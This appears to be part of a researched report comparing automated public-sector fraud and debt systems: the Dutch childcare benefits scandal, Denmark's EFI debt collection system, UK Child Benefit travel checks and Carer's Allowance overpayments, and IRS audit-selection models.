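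The first committee had not examined the risk profiles. A second committee, with a wider remit, found in *Blind voor mens en recht* (House of Representatives, 2024) that the use of data to fight fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that business cases had encouraged officials to look for fraud "even where none existed". The committee recommended abolishing the benefits system and warned that the underlying problems remained.

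The government had expected several thousand victims, but it has compensated about 44,000 people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources said that at least 20,000 of the people compensated were not victims. At €30,000 or more each, payments to those 20,000 would total at least €600 million.

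The dispute concerns parents whom the government compensated because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter. Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that records of these letters existed and were accurate. Politicians had known of the records but had not let the staff who assessed claims use them, partly because they feared treating parents unfairly again. The ministry replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. The letters are strong evidence against the government's stated reason for compensating these parents, but a parent who received one could still have faced a disproportionate demand. The ministry will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

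NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that by the autumn of 2026 the budget for the recovery operation was heading towards €12 billion. That is 480 times the €25 million that the business case was meant to recoup each year. The operation includes help with debts and support for children as well as payments to parents.

The government had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases before 2026, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work concerns additional damage, such as harm to people's health. Parents can claim for this damage through a government website and may receive an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to an independent foundation, SGH, which takes about three times as long.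 Four in five choose the foundation. SGH was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's deadline of the end of 2027 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026).

In October the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, time limits and support for parents, including those living abroad (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026). The government is still likely to miss its deadline. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

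## Denmark: automating debt collection with incomplete records

Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem (EFI), meaning "one shared collection system", was Denmark's attempt to automate the collection of debts owed to the state, the municipalities and other public bodies. The tax authority, SKAT, launched the first part in September 2013 and stopped all automatic collection two years later because some of it was unlawful. EFI handled debts that other authorities had already raised, such as unpaid taxes, fines and student loans, whereas in Australia and Michigan software determined that people owed money. Most of the debts in EFI were probably real, but SKAT often could not tell from its records which ones it could still lawfully collect.

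### What a collector has to know

The plan for a single system dates from 2005. The government wanted one collection authority, one set of rules and one system by 2007, according to the parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2014). By June 2015, EFI held 22.3 million claims, worth some DKK 68 billion (a euro is worth about 7.5 kroner), against about 1.1 million people and businesses. These figures come from *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter, Lønindeholdelse, Tvungne Betalingsordninger, og Betalingsevneberegning Budget* (2015), a review by Kammeradvokaten, the government's lawyers.

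A collector needs to know the legal basis of a claim, when it fell due, and where it ranks among the person's other debts. The collector also needs the limitation date, after which the authority can no longer enforce the claim. Some steps, such as a decision to withhold wages, usually interrupt the limitation period and start it again. The rules differ by type of claim, as in these examples, which SKAT supplied and the lawyers did not check:

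| Claim | Place in payment order | Limitation | Interest | Power to seize property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police fine | 1 | Cannot be interrupted | None | Yes |
| Coercive fine | 1 | Cannot be interrupted | None | No |
| Maintenance not advanced by the state | 2 | 3 years | Ordinary | Yes |
| Unpaid personal tax | 4 | 3 years | Ordinary | Yes |
| Defaulted student loan | 4 | 10 years | Compound | Yes |
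| Civil-law debt | 4 | 3 years | Ordinary | No |

Suppose someone's tax fell due in March 2010. If nothing interrupts the three-year period, SKAT cannot collect the money after March 2013. But if a transfer between computer systems replaces the due date with the transfer date, the claim will look enforceable for years longer. If the transfer instead loses a 2012 wage-withholding decision that interrupted the period, a valid claim will look expired. The first kind of error was a real problem. Gældsstyrelsen, the agency that later took over collection from SKAT, gave the example in *Oprydning* (2019) of data errors that make an expired debt look new.

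A wrong date on one debt can affect a person's other debts. For example, someone who owes a fine of DKK 2,000, maintenance of 3,000 and tax of 4,000, and pays 5,000, clears the fine and the maintenance. If the fine had already expired, SKAT has to decide whether to return the 2,000 or put it towards the tax. Kammeradvokaten heard of a case in which such a reallocation revived an old property tax debt that had appeared as paid when the owner sold the property.

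EFI had a field for the limitation date, but SKAT used it in ways that did not fit the law. The system did not divide interest by the collection step it belonged to, although parts of the interest could expire at different times. If people had no valid address in the official register, the system also did not use addresses they had given SKAT directly, so it could withhold their wages without warning them.

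### Staff left before the system worked

Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, examined the creation of the single collection authority in its report 13/2009, *Beretning til Statsrevisorerne om SKATs fusion af inddrivelsesområdet*. It found that SKAT had cut staff as planned. But parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted that SKAT still did not have EFI, the software meant to support the work, and had not made sure that it had staff with the right skills. The staff savings came years before the software. Some debts had also expired while local tax centres were transferring cases to a new national centre.

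In a speaking note from the 2012–13 parliamentary session, however, the tax ministry, Skatteministeriet, acknowledged that planned efficiencies had not happened because EFI was late. The two accounts may concern different savings, some from merging offices and others from automation.

Staff numbers then fell further. Skatteministeriet told parliament that collection had the equivalent of 1,111 full-time staff in 2011 and 886 in 2015. About two-thirds of that drop came after 2013, while SKAT was trying to get EFI to work. By 2017, after the shutdown, the number had risen to 1,050.

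Uncollected debt grew by 44% in constant prices, from DKK 56.0 billion at the end of 2006 to DKK 80.4 billion at the end of 2012, according to Skatteministeriet's *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015). The loss of staff and the recession that began in 2008 may both have contributed. The total for 2013 fell to DKK 65.2 billion, largely because the ministry changed what it counted. Among other things, it left out about DKK 14 billion in tax that people were still disputing. By June 2015 the total under the new count had risen to DKK 71.9 billion, and the ministry classed DKK 51.9 billion of that as uncollectable.

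The launch of EFI made matters worse for some creditors. DK Nyt, a news service for local government, reported that DKK 85 million in municipal debts had expired and that collection had slowed after the system arrived. According to the official status report *Offentlige restancer*, the rollout had "serious problems" in September 2014, including late and faulty deliveries from the supplier. Rigsrevisionen (2016) pointed out that even the ministry's early 2015 proposals for improving collection depended on EFI.

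### The legal review of 2015

In 2005, the Danish parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand) asked how the planned EFI system would comply with administrative law. The ombudsman received an answer almost nine years later, when part of EFI was already running.

Kammeradvokaten's review took six weeks in July and August 2015. The lawyers examined wage withholding, compulsory payment plans, limitation dates and the calculation of what people could afford to pay. They considered only people who lived in Denmark and did not run a business, and spot-checked ten types of claim. Because there was little reliable documentation of how the system worked, and SKAT had no overall picture of its automated decisions, the lawyers relied on test cases, actual files and workshops with staff.

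This was not a random sample, so it cannot give an error rate for the whole system. The lawyers also warned against applying their findings to functions they had not examined. But they had chosen wage withholding and compulsory payment plans partly because these were among the most intrusive and widely used measures.

According to EFI's own records, 3.9% of its claims had expired, or about 870,000 if that share applies to all 22.3 million. EFI still deducted such claims automatically from money the state owed the debtor, without any check. In these cases the limitation date was in the system, but the software did not use it.

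Better records would not have solved several other problems either. Before imposing a payment plan, SKAT should have shown the person the information it was using and let her comment. EFI skipped this step, so the lawyers considered all its compulsory plans invalid in principle. In some cases EFI withheld more of a person's wages than it had announced. In others it kept withholding wages after she had paid off the debt, then refunded the excess. It also had no legal basis for the fee it charged for restarting wage withholding.

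The calculation of what people could afford did not use fully up-to-date income information, or even all the information SKAT had. If a debtor sent in a household budget to correct the calculation, collection stopped until staff could deal with the budget. About 4,000 budgets were waiting, some since June 2014, and SKAT was handling the newest first.

Kammeradvokaten's *Notat om SKATs anvendelse af Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem (EFI) m.v* (2015) states that an authority has to follow the same law whether it decides a case by computer or by hand. The memo adds that if an authority knows that software is causing unlawful decisions, it must correct the errors before they affect anyone or stop using that part of the software.

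They did not think SKAT had to switch off everything. Many functions did not affect the public directly, and a complete stop might have let debts pile up uncontrollably. SKAT had also kept a log of known errors, and people could complain or go to court, although EFI gave people with police fines the wrong instructions for complaining. But they advised that SKAT had to stop all automatic collection from people and businesses unless it could immediately fix the errors or catch them by hand. Skatteministeriet told parliament that SKAT stopped this collection on 8 September 2015, the day it received the advice.

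The consultancy Accenture (2015) had meanwhile analysed the system's organisation, functions, technology, data and data migration. In a draft quoted by DK Nyt, the consultants wrote that EFI and its accounting system, DMI, had fundamental errors that nobody could ever repair. The ministry decided that month to close EFI, which had cost several hundred million kroner. It sued the supplier, KMD, for DKK 692 million and settled for DKK 200 million, partly in discounts on other contracts, according to DK Nyt.

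### Sorting 20 million claims

SKAT now had to find out which claims it could enforce. Skatteministeriet divided them into four groups in August 2015. In the table, the collectable value is the ministry's estimate of what the claims were worth, given that many debtors could not pay.

| Group | Claims (millions) | Face value (DKK billion) | Collectable value (DKK billion) | Estimated probability that a claim is enforceable |
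|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found enforceable ("white") | 3.6 | 12.9 | 7.7 | 99% |
| Potentially enforceable | 9.1 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 98% |
| Unclear ("grey") | 7.5 | 34.3 | 14.0 | 81% |
| In estate or insolvency proceedings | 0.3 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Total | 20.5 | 74.2 | 33.5 | 91% |

An 81% probability may be good enough for valuing a portfolio of debts, but it does not justify taking money from a particular person. If the figure holds for the number of grey claims, SKAT had about 6.1 million good claims mixed with 1.4 million that it could not enforce. Under Robodebt, officials treated doubtful records as proof of a debt, whereas Danish officials after September 2015 mostly treated them as a reason to wait. Waiting protected people with invalid debts but also let others avoid paying what they owed. Many of the invalid Danish claims were for money that people had once owed, such as expired tax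 bills, while many of the Australians pursued under Robodebt had never owed anything.

Checking every grey claim by hand would have made little financial sense. About 6.6 million of them had a collectable value of DKK 2,000 or less, with an average of DKK 316. Some 400,000 claims, about 5% of the total, accounted for roughly three-quarters of the collectable value.

### The repair

The replacement, Public Sector Revenue Management (PSRM), is an American system designed for tax authorities. Its developers released it in stages, and Gældsstyrelsen began using functions such as wage withholding one at a time. Development cost about DKK 1.3 billion. DMI stayed in use for older debts, and in 2018 the agency still pursued most debts only by deducting them from tax refunds.

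A new system could not supply missing facts about old claims. Skatteministeriet admitted that the clean-up was harder than expected, because large parts of the debt contained data errors as well as the limitation problems left by EFI. In 2019 caseworkers reviewed about 400,000 claims by hand and found that they could lawfully collect 325,000, worth DKK 4.1 billion. That is 81%, the same share as the 2015 estimate, but the match may be a coincidence because the agency had targeted its review.

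Delay also hurt debtors. The ombudsman investigated complaints about "unclarified" debts (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Gældsstyrelsens vejledning om muligheder for at afhjælpe udfordringer forbundet med uafklaret gæld*, 2025). The agency could not collect these debts because of data errors or doubts about their validity, and people could not pay them off either. Under a political agreement summarised by Skatteministeriet, such debts were to stop accruing interest, and the agency could write off up to DKK 2,000 per person. Some people may not have known that they owed anything. In June 2025 the tax minister corrected an earlier assurance to parliament that the agency had informed one group of debtors, because the agency could not document this in every case (Stoklund, 2025).

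In June 2026 the government decided to write off about 6.3 million more faulty claims, worth DKK 775 million, or around DKK 123 each. Most of the money was interest and fees. The new minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, accepted that excusing some people from paying might seem unfair, but said others had been unable to settle their debts for more than ten years. About 2.4 million faulty claims would remain (Sørensen, 2026, *Staten sletter gæld for 775 millioner*).

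Some people and businesses had paid doubtful debts to prove they were debt-free. The state expects to return about DKK 26 million to them, according to B.T.'s *Millioner skal tilbagebetales efter mangeårig usikkerhed om gæld* (2026). It will refund payments on debts of up to DKK 5,000 without examining the debts, and staff will review larger ones by hand during 2027. Some people will probably get back money they owed, but the state will avoid spending more on checks than the debts are worth.

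New doubtful claims are still arriving. In 2024 the tax ministry sent DKK 5.8 billion in new business debts for collection although it was unclear whether collecting them was lawful. Auditors at Rigsrevisionen (2025) criticised this practice.

### Uncollected debt in 2026

Public bodies were owed DKK 164 billion in June 2026, according to B.T.'s *Knap en halv million færre har gæld til det offentlige* (2026). This is more than twice the 2015 total, without adjusting for inflation, but less than the DKK 172.2 billion that Rigsrevisionen (2024) gave for the end of 2023. The number of people in debt has fallen by 454,000 since 2023, to 687,000. An agency official attributed the fall to an online payment service, deductions from wages and tax refunds, and write-offs of small debts.

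Gældsstyrelsen's 2025 target was to remove DKK 29.1 billion of debt, counting both money collected and debts written off. Writing off a claim that nobody can lawfully collect is sensible, but under this target the agency got the same credit for writing off a krone as for collecting one. Writing off small debts can also reduce the number of debtors while barely changing the total owed. In mid-2025, about 500,000 residents owed DKK 108 billion, according to Gældsstyrelsen (2026). A year later, 463,000 residents owed DKK 109 billion (Jyllands-Posten's *Borgere over 50 år står for halvdelen af gælden til det offentlige* (2026)).

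## United Kingdom: Child Benefit travel checks and Carer's Allowance debts

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit for more than 23,000 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Most turned out to be entitled to it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made almost the opposite mistake with Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. For years it received payroll data suggesting that some carers were earning too much to qualify, but it left about half of the alerts unread and later demanded the accumulated benefit back.

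### What the travel records could show

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, parents must live in the UK to receive it, but after they claim for a newborn, HMRC may not hear from them again until the child is 16. Some move abroad without telling HMRC. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, HMRC at first conservatively estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to such cases, a small part of the £270 million it estimates it overpays in Child Benefit each year.

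The Home Office, which runs the border, compared Child Benefit claims with the details that airlines collect from passengers before they travel. It sent HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks, and warned that the data could not prove where anyone lived.

A recorded exit with no recorded return does not necessarily mean that someone has emigrated. The person may have cancelled the trip or missed the flight but stayed in the data. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a mother who was recorded as taking a flight when she was in hospital with sepsis. Others may have come home by a route the records did not cover. The comparison used only flights, so a family that flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to be still abroad. Many people in Northern Ireland fly back to Dublin and cross the land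 border. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who lost her benefit after a trip to Italy.

Border officials could not fill these gaps. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals was not in the systems the Home Office used to share data.

### A successful pilot

HMRC tested the idea between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as a claimant's death or a government posting overseas. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records and removed another 527 people who appeared to still have a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It decided that 61% of them were ineligible,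 compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks.

Because few claimants had moved abroad, the travel data still produced many false positives. If the 527 people with UK jobs were all eligible, the data wrongly flagged 1,938 people, about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample but 46% of the matches HMRC investigated.

The true share may have been higher. HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not reply, so a parent who never opened the letter could count as a correct detection. The 80% figure for Robodebt's first letters had the same weakness.

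### What changed before the expansion

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process, so that it would happen only after HMRC had stopped the payments. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staffing was the main reason. It had planned to use people with experience of tax credit investigations, but they were not available in time, and it thought the check required too much judgement for the temporary staff who replaced them. An internal audit later found that no senior official had been responsible for the project and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the check.

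HMRC also sent a new form to anyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The pilot form had 14 questions, while the new one had 73, in a 14-page letter. HMRC added questions because it had found it needed more information about people with residence rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the form to British citizens as well. It did not test the new form before sending it.

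The search period also changed by accident. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office now searched the previous five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout began. As a result, the checks flagged some parents over trips they had taken before their child was born.

HMRC continued to suspend payments immediately, saying this was in line with its other small-scale checks, and took the pilot's results as confirmation. In its equality assessment, HMRC described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden" and preferred this to asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their claims. That is a fair comparison of the paperwork, but a family with two children also lost about £45 a week while it looked for tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor.

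HMRC also said that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend. But without the payroll check, that person had little information that could contradict the travel match.

### Who lost their payments

The rollout started in August 2025, and by the end of October HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims. The table shows the position in April 2026, with percentages based on the number of matches HMRC investigated.

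| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 14,156 families, or 59%, lost their payments and then got them back. Other published figures are lower. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, a press summary, gives over 8,000 eligible claimants, apparently excluding those cleared by the payroll check. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives about 13,700.

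Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the fall in accuracy. If HMRC had first cleared the 5,327 families with UK jobs, 49% of its enquiries would have found an ineligible claimant, still well below the pilot's 61%. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. This probably let some ineligible people through, but the difference could also mean that the pilot had cut off eligible parents who could not produce the paperwork. The longer search period may also have brought in more false matches.

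HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. Its main performance figures counted ineligible claims and losses prevented. It had no target for how it treated claimants, and its complaint figures, which combined all Child Benefit checks, had not risen. It learned of the problem mainly from telephone calls, members of Parliament and the press.

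### Savings forecasts and repairs

Based on the pilot, HMRC had forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for each pound spent. The government normally asks for at least £3. HMRC expected to save £128 million in the first year but now estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It fell short mostly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned.

The £60 million estimate comes from about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. That is nearly three years of benefit for a family with two children, so the estimate depends on how long people would have kept claiming if HMRC had not intervened. The cost to eligible families barely appears in the accounts. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

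HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and gave people four more weeks to reply. It also brought back a simplified payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It closed 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, leaving about 1,000 families who had waited at least two months.

When the checks resumed in March 2026, HMRC checked payroll records first and gave people a month to respond before suspending payments. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data. HMRC excluded cases where the child was born after the absence and people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week, rising to 100 in late April. The data still cannot show where someone lives, but wrongly flagged families now have time to explain before they lose money.

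### How a few pounds of earnings become a large debt

Carer's Allowance was worth £83.30 a week in 2025–26. To qualify, a person must spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability and earn no more than £196 a week after tax, National Insurance contributions and certain expenses. A carer who earns a penny more loses the whole allowance for that week.

Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*, which ministers commissioned in December 2024, explained that the government intends the earnings limit as a proxy for the hours a person has left for caring, not as a means test. The limit equals 16 hours' work at the National Living Wage, the main legal minimum. The proxy is crude because someone on twice that wage reaches the limit in about eight hours, even though she has more time left to care.

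One carer in the review worked 15 hours a week on the minimum wage. When the government raised the wage, her pay went 15p a week over the limit. By the time DWP noticed, she had exceeded the limit by less than £5 in total but owed more than £2,000.

If the same thing happened for a full year at 2025–26 rates, the sums would be:

- Earnings above the limit: 52 × £0.15 = £7.80
- Debt: 52 × £83.30 = £4,331.60

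The debt is about 555 times the excess. If the allowance fell by a pound for each extra pound of earnings, the carer would owe £7.80. Under the present rule, earning anything between £196 and £279.30 leaves her worse off than staying at the limit. Since April 2025 the government has tied the limit to the minimum wage, which should prevent this particular case from recurring, but a small bonus or an extra shift can still push a carer over the limit.

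### The alerts DWP did not read

DWP could have caught such debts early. Since 2018, its Verify Earnings and Pensions Service has used HMRC's payroll data to generate an alert when a carer appears to earn too much. From 2020–21 to 2023–24, DWP dealt with only about half of these alerts, which government auditors found was enough to meet DWP's targets for reducing benefit spending. The business case for the service counted money recovered and overpayments prevented, but Sayce pointed out that nobody seems to have considered the value of using the service to warn carers.

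An algorithm ranked alerts for staff by the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, but not by how far the carer's earnings exceeded the limit. The system deleted an alert after 187 days if no new one arrived for the same person. A new alert restarted the 187-day count, and at least one case stayed in the queue for more than five years. When caseworkers opened a case, they checked earnings as far back as 2019, so a carer could be asked to repay years of benefit at once.

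In 2022–23, DWP investigated 50,000 alerts and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 of them, about a quarter. It dealt with 76% of alerts in 2024–25, and the success rate stayed about the same. If the algorithm had been selecting the alerts most likely to involve an overpayment, the rate should have fallen as staff dealt with a larger share of them. The remaining alerts were therefore probably about as likely to involve one, which would mean that DWP missed roughly 12,500 chances a year to stop an overpayment, though some would have concerned the same people.

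Between 2019 and 2024, DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for about one in five carers who combined Carer's Allowance with paid work. In February 2025, about 86,900 people still owed money from such overpayments. The average new Carer's Allowance overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which suggests that DWP was finding them sooner. But 339 of the overpayments it found in 2023–24 exceeded £10,000.

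DWP says that the alerts were a second line of defence and that carers have a legal duty to report changes in their earnings. It told Parliament in 2019 that it had given the system enough staff. It had also told claimants about the link with HMRC, partly to deter fraud. Some carers concluded that if they were earning too much, someone would have told them.

HMRC's payroll records could have prevented much of the harm in both British cases. HMRC stopped using them to clear parents who were plainly working in the UK, while DWP left payroll alerts about carers' earnings in a queue. These alerts were not especially accurate, and uncovered an overpayment less often than the travel matches uncovered an ineligible claim. Some concerned carers who had already reported their earnings, or whose expenses brought their earnings under the limit. But a false alert does little harm if DWP uses it as a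 reason to contact the carer, whereas a false travel match cost a family its income. In a trial in summer 2024, DWP texted over 3,500 carers whose earnings had triggered an alert, and identified about 2,500 overpayments. It considered the trial too labour-intensive in that form but kept testing text alerts.

More than 100 organisations asked the government to write off large debts where DWP could have warned the carer sooner. Sayce recommended cancelling debts only where carers could not have known what to report, which she found was true of many people with irregular pay. She thought DWP's delay was a serious failing, but that it did not remove a carer's duty to report.

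### When averaging would have helped

Regulations from 1996 allow officials to average a carer's fluctuating earnings, either over a regular cycle of work or over five weeks or another period that gives a more accurate result. They set no rule for when officials must do so. After a tribunal decision in 2012, DWP averaged only future earnings, and in 2020 it issued internal guidance so restrictive that several staff told the review they had never had a case that qualified. DWP did not publish this guidance, and carers could still read on the government's website that their earnings might be averaged.

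Unlike Australian law, British law allowed DWP to average earnings, and DWP created doubtful debts by refusing to do so. The table shows three carers' debts after a year at 2025–26 rates, with averaging over a two-week cycle.

| Weekly earnings | Debt if DWP assesses each week | Debt if DWP averages |
|---|---|---|
| £196.15 every week | £4,331.60 | £4,331.60 |
| £150 and £230 in alternate weeks | £2,165.80 | £0 |
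| £190 and £210 in alternate weeks | £2,165.80 | £4,331.60 |

The last carer would be better off without averaging. DWP had a related objection to averaging over a whole year, because a carer might collect the allowance for 12 months and then learn that she had to repay all of it. Sayce accepted that the concern was reasonable, but thought carers should have a say in the averaging period and could choose to take the risk.

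Some of the debts should also have been offset by Universal Credit that DWP owed the same carers. About 70% of people who receive Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit, and DWP reduces Universal Credit by a pound for each pound of the allowance. Suppose a carer on both benefits loses a year's allowance of £4,331.60. If her household was entitled to at least that much extra Universal Credit, DWP paid it the right total and owes her as much in Universal Credit as she owes in Carer's Allowance. But the two computer systems are not linked, so she could receive the demand months before the arrears, or repay the debt and never receive them. DWP could not tell the review how often this had happened.

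### The government's response and the reassessment

The government published the *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) on 25 November 2025, the same day as the review, and accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations in whole or in part. Ministers agreed that the guidance on fluctuating earnings had been wrong from 2015 until the summer of 2025, a period about five years longer than that covered by the guidance the review had criticised most. They said that DWP had corrected the guidance and that extra staff would let the department deal with every payroll alert. They only partly accepted the proposal to give carers a say in the averaging period. DWP will not automatically offset Carer's Allowance debts against Universal Credit until 2027–28 at the earliest, but it is looking into doing so manually.

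In 2026, DWP began reassessing overpayments from 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025, and it may refund people who have already repaid, according to its page *Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*. The Sayce review had also recommended that DWP cancel affected debts from 2012 onward. Public Sector Executive's *New review to support thousands of carers with debts* reported that tens of thousands of carers could expect DWP to reduce, cancel or refund their debts. The minister had earlier assured carers in *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance* that the issue "doesn't affect many cases".

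The larger estimate is plausible. About 144,500 carers were combining the allowance with paid work in late 2024, and DWP research found that two in five working recipients had hours that changed from week to week. That is nearly 58,000 carers with varying hours at any one time, and far more over ten years, though many will have stayed under the earnings limit.

Old cases will be hard to check because DWP normally deletes documents after 24 months, and used to delete them after 14. A carer may have reported her earnings without either side being able to prove it. The review recommended that DWP believe carers who say they reported their earnings unless it has evidence against them.

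Correct averaging will not help the woman who earned 15p too much, because she was over the limit every week. She would have needed a taper instead of the cut-off. The government is considering one but says it is probably several years away, because DWP would first have to replace its computer systems.

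## United States: tax audits selected under different objectives

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns as well as the ones it suspects, so it has a fair idea of what a cross-section of taxpayers owed. Two overlapping teams of researchers used these random audits to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit, and compared how much unpaid tax each method would find and whose returns it would select. These simulations come close to rerunning the audits with a different objective, which nobody can do for Robodebt or the Dutch childcare checks.

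### How the IRS chooses returns

Much of the controversy concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which goes to about 31 million low- and middle-income working households. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. To claim a child, a person must be related to the child in one of several specified ways and live with them for more than half the year. Those facts are hard to check from tax records, and about a quarter of EITC spending is improper.

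The IRS selected about three-quarters of its Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits for 2014 through the Dependent Database. This software applies rules and risk scores to tax returns and other records, such as birth certificates and custody decisions, and no examiner reviews its choices. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail and opened about two-thirds of them before paying the refund.

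In an audit by post, the IRS asks an EITC claimant for documents on one or two points, and generally disallows the credit if she does not reply. These audits take very little staff time. An EITC audit cost the IRS about $23 on average, or $370 if the claimant had a sizeable business. It can cost the claimant much more, because the IRS usually holds back her refund until the audit ends.

The IRS judges its selection partly by the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that end without a change to the tax due, or one minus precision. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this rate was the main measure of the Dependent Database's performance. But the IRS counted an audit as a change if the taxpayer did not respond or sent too little evidence. One study found that up to 75% of EITC audits by mail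 resulted in a finding of noncompliance for such reasons, including undeliverable mail.

As in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, unanswered letters could therefore make the selection look more accurate. The IRS also used past results to plan new audits, so it could keep choosing the kinds of people who do not reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others. Leaving unanswered audits out of the calculation, as GAO recommended, would help, but the no-change rate would still give a $300 error the same weight as a $30,000 one.

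### Three taxpayers

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of these people. The figures are invented, and the expected amount is the chance of underreporting multiplied by the amount at stake.

| Taxpayer | Chance of underreporting | Amount if so | Expected amount | Cost of audit | Expected amount per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter who may have left out some tips | 90% | $400 | $360 | $50 | $7 |
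| Parent who may have claimed a credit wrongly | 50% | $4,000 | $2,000 | $25 | $80 |
| Business owner who may have hidden income | 20% | $40,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $4 |

With the same facts and no prediction errors, the IRS would audit a different person under each of three objectives. If it ranks people by the probability that an audit will find unpaid tax, it audits the waiter. If it ranks them by expected dollars recovered, it audits the business owner, although four out of five such audits would find nothing. If it maximizes the money recovered per dollar spent, it audits the parent.

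In machine learning, predicting whether someone underreported is a classification task, and predicting how much they underreported is a regression task. The two tasks differ in their target variable, which developers of welfare risk scores in France and Amsterdam also had to choose.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested both objectives on about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. They then simulated auditing the top 0.644% of taxpayers as ranked by each model, which matches the average audit rate in those years. For classification, they counted only taxpayers who underreported by more than $200 as underreporting. The table scales the results to the whole country for one year.

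| Ranking | Unpaid tax found | No-change rate | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, older linear model | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Probability, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected amount, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge of the amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The linear model resembles the method the IRS has traditionally used. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was much better than the linear model at identifying people who had underreported, but it found only half as much money. It selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and no one from the top fifth, although high earners underreported more often and by larger amounts. One likely reason is that their errors are harder to predict, so a model that selects near-certain cases leaves them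 out.

When the random forest predicted amounts instead, it found more than three times as much and shifted audits towards people with high incomes. But nearly a quarter of the audits fell on people who had underreported by $200 or less, compared with about one in 28 when the model predicted probabilities. The no-change rate is a poor measure of revenue, but it matters to honest taxpayers because it measures how often audits fall on people who owe little or nothing more.

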